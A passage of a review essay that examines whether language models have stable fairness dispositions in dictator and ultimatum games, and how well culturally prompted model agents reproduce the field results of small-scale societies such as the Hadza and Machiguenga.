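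A disposition should also connect a player's answers in different roles. Barr and colleagues' model of inequality aversion turns a dictator's gift into a prediction of the lowest offer the same player should accept. Applying their formula to Li and Shirado's averages gives these figures:

| Model | Mean dictator gift | Predicted minimum acceptable offer | Measured mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 44% | 10% |
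| DeepSeek V3 | 49% | 40% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 21% | 8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28% | 20% | 22% |

(The table leaves out o1 because its average gift doesn't represent any of its runs.) Only R1 fits, much as the Emory students did among the human groups. The other models give as though they strongly disliked unequal shares but accept offers as though they hardly minded them. A poor fit rules out a single dislike of inequality as the source of both answers, but it doesn't prove that a player has no stable disposition, since many human societies failed the same test.

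Looking inside a model is another way to distinguish a remembered answer from a disposition. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. As a dictator, it gave 46% under a neutral prompt, close to the 49% it gave when the prompt described it as generous and well above the 22% it gave when the prompt described it as selfish.

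The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which match recognisable ideas. They selected the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts. Copying feature values from one condition into the other moved the gifts toward the amounts given in the other condition. Under the generous prompt, replacing only the features linked to step-by-step reasoning lowered giving by 10 points, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen features lowered it by less than one point.

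Zhang and colleagues also combined the differences into a single adjustment and applied it with no persona in the prompt. Applying it in the generous direction moved the model's dictator gifts towards half, and reversing it moved them towards zero. The adjustment also raised or lowered the model's offers and minimum acceptable offers in the ultimatum game, but barely affected its answers to three reasoning puzzles. One adjustment would be unlikely to shift behaviour in both games if the model had only memorised a separate answer for each.

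This is good evidence of a common internal cause, but weaker evidence of a stable character. The researchers found the adjustment by telling the model to be generous or selfish, so it may control how the model plays those roles. Without the adjustment, the same model sent only 16% of its money in a trust game, where the partner can return part of what it receives. The model gave away nearly three times that share when it could get nothing back, which simple generosity doesn't easily explain.

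The mood of a prompt can also affect how much a model gives. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models gave more in dictator games when the prompt was sad than when it was neutral, while the effect on other models was less consistent.

### Does later training create the default?

Einwiller and colleagues suggest, among several other explanations, that models may learn in training that a fair split is a "safe" answer. The evidence is indirect. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and the finished model its developer made from it. They measured how well each model predicted more than 10,000 human decisions in multi-round games such as bargaining and price negotiation. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Shapira and colleagues infer that later training teaches models to expect approved behaviour,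 whereas real people also bluff and retaliate.

In games with only one round, however, the finished models predicted people better, by about four comparisons to one. The dictator and ultimatum games also have one round. Shapira and colleagues found that the finished models' predictions in these games were closer to Nash equilibrium, which in the dictator game would mean giving nothing. So "normative" in their title covers both what people approve of and what game theory prescribes, and these conflict when someone divides money. They also tested predictions of other people's choices, whereas a default is what the model itself would choose.

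Later training doesn't necessarily push every model the same way either. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares base and finished models on situations where a cultural norm conflicts with a person's own preference. Training made Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen more likely to favor the preference, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm. Reasoning training, which is also added later, seems to reduce giving. If later training creates the equal split, it does so in some models and partly undoes it in others.

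Researchers could directly test where a default split comes from by having both base models and the finished models built from them play the dictator game. If the base models' gifts varied widely, as people's do, and the finished models gave half, later training would be the likely cause. If both gave half, the default would probably come from the text the base models were trained on.

### What people expect of a model that plays for them

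People may apply different norms to a model than to a person. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 British adults to rate all 11 ways of dividing £10 in the dictator game, from very inappropriate to very appropriate. Half rated a person's choices, and half rated the choices of a model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, so the ratings measure what people think others find appropriate, which is closer to a fairness norm than an average offer is.

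An equal split had the highest average rating whether a person or a model chose the split. But people rated 8 of the 11 splits, those giving away £0 to £7, as less appropriate when a model chose them. The largest gap was at £4, where the model's average rating was 0.21 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap for an equal split was 0.20. About 40% of each group considered half the most appropriate gift. Nearly twice as many people considered giving away the whole £10 most appropriate for the model as for the person, so a minority seem to expect more generosity from a model.

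In a second experiment, 1,505 American adults rated how appropriate it was to refuse each possible ultimatum offer. They rated a refusal by a model on a person's behalf about as appropriate as a refusal by the person, so they don't seem to mind a model enforcing a norm. They rated refusing an offer from a model as more appropriate than refusing the same offer from a person only when the offer was more than half. For low offers, the difference was not significant.

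That is hard to reconcile with earlier experiments, cited by Niszczota and Antoniou, in which people refused unfair offers from AI systems more often than from humans. People may resent a low offer more when it comes from a machine without thinking it more appropriate to refuse. The greater tolerance for refusing generous offers resembles the refusals in Papua New Guinea, but we can't tell from the ratings whether people suspected a trick, thought the model was careless with its user's money, or had some other reason.

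Only Britons and Americans took part, and many of them live in places where an equal split of a windfall is the usual ideal. A model's default could serve people elsewhere badly. If GPT-4o answered for a Gusii responder as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiment, it would accept $1 out of $100, even though most Gusii would refuse less than about $40.

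## Can language models reproduce the norms of a particular society?

A model that accepts $1 out of $100 on behalf of a Gusii responder might do better if it were told who the responder was. Cultural prompting means instructing a model to answer as a member of a named society, or in that society's language. This might bring out the right norm if models have learned how different peoples divide things, but it should change little if they have learned only one fairness convention. Only one study seems to have tried cultural prompting with named societies in the ultimatum and dictator games.

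### Six synthetic societies

In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) created six "synthetic cultural agents", each a language model with a written profile of one society. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the populations that psychologists study most. Five of the agents represent peoples who played the ultimatum game in the first round of field experiments: the Hadza, the Machiguenga, the Tsimane, the Aché and the Orma. The sixth represents the Yanomami of the Venezuelan and Brazilian Amazon, who have never played either game, as far as the researchers know.

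To write a profile of a society, a program searched Google for what characterises it and collected the text of the top results. The program cut this text into chunks and picked the ten most relevant. GPT-4 (the model used in the published code) then summarised these chunks in a profile covering daily life, kinship, economy, political ideas and values. GPT-3.5 received the profile with an instruction to answer "as if you were a representative member of such tribe".

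The stake was $10, which the prompt described as a day's work. The researchers asked each agent for a yes or no to each of 11 splits, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, instead of asking it to name an offer. They repeated each question 100 times, so an agent gave 1,100 answers in each of three roles: dictator, ultimatum proposer and ultimatum responder. Each agent also had to explain every answer, which let them check its arithmetic. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions without a profile and treated its answers as the WEIRD benchmark.

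The agents' answers differed significantly between societies in all three roles. González Bonorino and colleagues conclude that the agents qualitatively resemble real people from the same societies. They point out that the Machiguenga and Tsimane agents were more self-interested than the Aché agent, as we might expect of peoples who cooperate mainly within the family.

### Checking the agents against people

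A significant difference between agents shows that the profiles changed GPT-3.5's answers, but not that the answers moved in the right direction. The published counts allow a stricter check.

The table compares the agents with the first-round results of Henrich and colleagues. The third column is the average of all the splits that an agent agreed to offer as an ultimatum proposer. The last two columns cover offers of 20% or less, leaving out offers of nothing for the agents:

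| Society | Mean offer by people | Average split the agent agreed to offer | Low offers refused by people | Low offers refused by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 48% | 55% | 0 of 2 | 158 of 200 |
| Orma | 44% | 58% | none made | 154 of 200 |
| Tsimane | 37% | 56% | 0 of 5 | 149 of 200 |
| Hadza | 33% | 55% | 9 of 21 | 173 of 200 |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 57% | 1 of 10 | 107 of 200 |
| Yanomami | no data | 46% | no data | 189 of 200 |

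Mean offers among the five peoples with field data spanned 22 percentage points, but their agents' averages spanned only 4, and all of those averages were above half. The Machiguenga's most common offer was 15%, yet their agent was the most willing to give half or more. It agreed to offer 60% in 75 of 100 runs and 20% in only 7. This also seems inconsistent with the claim that the Machiguenga agent was more self-interested than the Aché agent, which agreed to offer 60% in 51 runs.

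The comparison isn't exact, because a person makes one offer while an agent could agree to make several. But if the agents had reflected how these peoples play, the Machiguenga agent should at least have agreed to make small offers more often than large ones.

The responder agents did a little better. Among the five peoples with field data, the Hadza refused low offers most often, and so did the Hadza agent. But all the agents refused far more often than the people they simulated. The Tsimane refused nothing, while their agent refused about three-quarters of low offers. The agents also refused very generous offers, which neither the Hadza nor the Tsimane did in the second round. The Tsimane agent refused an offer of the whole stake in 44 of 100 runs.

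González Bonorino and colleagues write that the Hadza agent refused low offers significantly more often than both the Tsimane and the Machiguenga agents. Their table of comparisons supports this only for the Machiguenga. The Hadza agent refused 77 offers in 100 and the Tsimane agent 68, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The dictator results are harder to interpret. Across all six agents, only 178 of 6,600 answers were yes. A real dictator has to choose some division, so each of the 600 sets of 11 questions should have produced at least one yes. The wording probably caused the shortfall. The prompt had an experimenter propose that the agent give "at most" a certain amount, and asked whether it accepted. An agent could have said no because it wanted to give more, wanted to give less, or objected to the proposal.

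The few yes answers also conflict with the field data where a comparison is possible. The Tsimane agent agreed to give nothing in 21 of 100 runs and the Hadza agent in 7, a significant difference. But in the researchers' own summary of the fieldwork, the most common dictator offer was half among the Tsimane and 0 to 10% among the Hadza.

That summary also has a mistake. It lists the Orma's offers as about 31% in the ultimatum game and 40% to 50% in the dictator game, but the Orma offered 44% and 31%. The researchers seem to have swapped the two games, so they compared the Orma agent with the wrong figures.

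They suggest that the high refusal rates might reflect a limitation of the agents or changes in these societies since the fieldwork, because people with more contact with markets may refuse more. The second explanation is possible, but almost any mismatch between the agents and the fieldwork could be interpreted as evidence of social change. Only new games with the same peoples could test it.

### Copying, stereotype or norm

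Even where an agent matches people, it may be repeating published results from GPT-3.5's training text or from the web search. In *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, a revised version of the paper, the same researchers concede that their check fails Ludwig and colleagues' proposed standard that the results used to test a model must not appear in its training data. They reply that repeating known results would still be useful if it made an agent more representative. But an agent is most useful for a society that nobody has tested, where there are no published results to repeat.

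Copying from the published results doesn't explain much here, because the agents mostly failed to match them. An agent copying the Machiguenga results would have offered 15% or 25%. Copying could explain why the Hadza agent refused so many offers, but so could a profile that describes the Hadza as egalitarian.

The agent's explanations make the profile the more likely source. The Hadza agent refused to offer $6 out of $10, citing its culture's emphasis on equality and communal sharing. As a responder, it also rejected an offer of $6 because it would receive more than the proposer. These choices follow reasonably from a description of the Hadza as people who share, but they poorly match how the Hadza play, since Hadza proposers on average kept most of the money.

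The agent seems to have learned what the Hadza are known for and acted it out consistently. That is closer to a stereotype than to a norm, which would include when the rule applies, how people get around it and what they do when nobody can see them. General descriptions of a people rarely cover these things. The web search for the Hadza returned pages from Wikipedia, National Geographic and an American radio network, and González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that WEIRD people wrote most of their sources. They suggest instead using songs and stories that ethnographers have collected.

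González Bonorino and colleagues also propose a better test: build an agent for a people nobody has studied and record its answers before running the games with them. The Yanomami agent could have been a first step, but it is hard to say what it predicts. It accepted 4 of 1,100 dictator splits. They call its behaviour the closest to that of a self-interested player, but a dictator who wanted only money would always agree to give nothing, and this one agreed once in 100 runs. In the revised version, they speculate that the Yanomami may not want the obligations that exchange creates, much as Tracer suggested for the Au and the Gnau. A simpler explanation is that this profile made GPT-3.5 say no to almost everything, since the agent also gave the fewest yes answers in the other two roles.

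Matching the field data wouldn't be enough either. *General Social Agents* (2025) gives the example of a $20 dictator game in which people offered between $6 and $9. A model told to pick random numbers from 6 to 9 would match these offers better than one told that it was human, but that instruction wouldn't help it predict what people do in a different game. Similarly, a prompt to offer 15% or 25% would reproduce most Machiguenga offers. To show that a model had captured something about the Machiguenga, researchers could adjust its profile to fit their ultimatum offers and then test whether it predicted their play in the common-fund game.

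*Sparks of Rationality* found that most models, like people, refused ultimatum game offers more often when the prompt conveyed sadness or disgust. The researchers suggest that this, too, may be because studies of the game are so common in training data.

### Closest to WEIRD people

Even without being given a cultural profile, a language model gives answers that resemble some populations' more than others'. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) compared the models of that time with psychological data from many countries. The models' answers were unusual compared with those of humanity as a whole and closest to those of people in WEIRD societies. The resemblance was weaker for populations culturally further from these societies, with a correlation of −0.70 between resemblance and cultural distance. They argue that the models' training text doesn't capture the full psychological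 diversity of the world's people.

Those models are now old, but the skew seems to persist in newer ones. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked a multilingual model to judge civic and moral questions in several languages and compared its answers with two large international surveys of values. The answers varied with the language, but they agreed best with those of people in WEIRD countries. The study tested only one model, and it asked survey questions about morals rather than having the model make decisions about money.

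González Bonorino and colleagues use GPT-3.5 without a profile to represent WEIRD people, yet it refused almost every offer of half or less, and the offer it most often agreed to make was 60%. Students in rich countries hardly ever refuse half. A model whose opinions resemble those of Americans may therefore still divide money differently from every group of people tested so far.

We also can't infer from this skew which fairness norm a model would copy from WEIRD people, because they disagree about fairness. Norwegian and American spectators, for example, accept different amounts of inequality. The evidence supports the claim that models' answers most resemble those of WEIRD people, but not the much stronger claim that models have inherited one convention from them.

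### Does the language of the prompt matter?

Writing the prompt in another language is a less direct form of cultural prompting. A model trained on Hindi text may have learned how Hindi speakers expect people to divide things, and a prompt in Hindi might lead it to apply those expectations without naming any society.

*The Language of Bargaining* (2026) reports games between models in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati, including an ultimatum game in which the two sides could talk. In one version of the prompts, language significantly affected the responder's earnings (p = 0.004) but not the proposer's (p = 0.09). After correction for multiple comparisons, the responder's earnings in Gujarati differed from those in English and Hindi. Earnings in English did not differ significantly from those in Hindi or Punjabi.

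The effect exists, but it doesn't follow a simple divide between English and Indian languages. To call it a Gujarati norm, researchers would need to show that Gujarati speakers differ from Hindi speakers in how they bargain, and in the same direction as the models do. Otherwise the difference could come from how well the models handle each language.

Prompt language also affected cooperation in repeated games. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), versions of Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT played ten rounds of a public goods game with prompts in English or Vietnamese. Cooperation started at roughly 40% to 60% in both languages but often fell faster and further in Vietnamese. The researchers suggest that the models interpreted an early free-rider more pessimistically in Vietnamese.

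Experimenters have to rule out translation as a simpler explanation for differences between prompt languages. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measured how much cooperation changed when all the payoffs in a game were multiplied by ten different factors. Within every model, the size of the change differed about twofold between prompt languages. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts, unlike the others, described the outcomes as penalties while telling the model to maximise its reward, so the paper does not attribute the differences to language or culture.

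Language is also an imprecise way to select a norm, since Tsimane villages that share a language gave between 28% and 51% in the dictator game. Many small-scale societies have little written text for a model to learn from, which is one reason González Bonorino and colleagues wrote profiles instead of training a separate model for each people.

### Too little variety within a group

If a better profile made the Machiguenga agent offer 26% every time, the agent would match the group's mean but never make the most common Machiguenga offer, 15%, or the occasional offer of half. Most of the variation in offers is between people in the same society, so an agent like this would miss most of it.

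Survey experiments suggest that language models tend to understate how much people within a group disagree. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compares real Americans' answers about abortion and immigration with those of simulated Americans from the same demographic groups. The comparison uses the variation ratio, the share of a group that doesn't give its most common answer. On abortion, the ratio was below 5% in about 80% of the groups that GPT-4 and the largest Llama model simulated, so more than 95% of the people in each of those groups gave the same answer. The simulated answers on immigration were even more uniform. Real groups disagreed far more. The models may therefore pick the majority's opinion correctly and still misrepresent the group.

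When a language model simulates a person, it has no information about them beyond the prompt. According to *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), a model can't distinguish between people with the same demographic profile, so it can't predict how they will differ. The paper also found that some real answers can correct a model's estimate for a whole population, but predicting individuals remains hard.

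*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes what looks like the opposite problem, in which models exaggerate differences between groups. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, the real figure is about 1.5% and the simulated one is as high as 67%.

Much of this exaggeration could come from models producing too little variety within groups. Suppose that, of 100 units of variance among people, 10 lie between groups and 90 within them. A model gets every group's average right but shrinks the standard deviation within groups to a quarter of the real size. The variance within groups falls to 90/16, or about 5.6 units, while the variance between groups stays at 10. Groups now account for 10/15.6, or 64%, of the total. The dictator game is close to this example, because differences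 between societies accounted for 10.5% of the variation in second-round offers. A model could also reach a figure like 64% by pushing the averages apart, and the percentage alone doesn't show which it did.

The synthetic cultural agents made a different mistake, because their average splits varied too little between societies. Models' training data probably contains much more about how American conservatives and liberals differ than about how Machiguenga and Aché villagers divide money. So a model may exaggerate differences that its training data covers well and miss others.

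The agents' varied answers also don't show that they captured the variety within a society. González Bonorino and colleagues say in their revised version that they did not model variation in the population and that each agent represents its society as a whole. The variation between the 100 runs comes from randomness in how GPT-3.5 chooses words. The researchers could have increased or reduced it by changing a setting called temperature, without changing the society's profile. So 100 runs are not a sample of 100 Hadza, and a significant difference between two agents is little evidence of what a second profile of the same people would have produced.

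The training that follows text prediction may make a model's answers more uniform. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) calls this loss of variety "consensus collapse" and reports that this training makes the flattening of groups worse. This gives some support to the idea that developers impose a default, though the evidence comes from surveys, not games.

Several methods recover some of the missing variety. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) presents a method that matched the real spread of answers to two World Values Survey questions, about competition and satisfaction with the political system, more closely than older methods did. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), earlier researchers also improved simulations by training models on survey answers or basing agents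 on interviews. But these methods need data from individuals, and collecting it in a small-scale society requires the fieldwork that the simulation was meant to avoid.

A simulation also has to reproduce how people's answers to different questions are related, as well as the spread of answers to each one. In real people, these relationships are often loose. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* cites work showing that models answer "too consistently", and that neither personas nor further training reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. Real Shuar players' offers in the dictator game had little to do with their offers in the ultimatum game, so a simulated Shuar village in which generous dictators were always generous proposers would be wrong even if the average offer in each game was right.

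The errors matter to anyone who uses a simulated group to plan a real offer. The average Hadza responder in the second round would accept offers as low as 25%. If every simulated responder had that threshold, they would all accept an offer of half, but 16% of real Hadza responders refused it.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas* summarises research in which models seem to describe a group's range of answers better than they act it out. Asking a model how many Machiguenga in 100 would offer 10%, 20% and so on may therefore work better than having it play a Machiguenga 100 times. Nobody seems to have tried this with the ultimatum game. The cleanest test would use a society whose results are not yet published, because a model may have memorised what the 21 proposers in Camisea offered.
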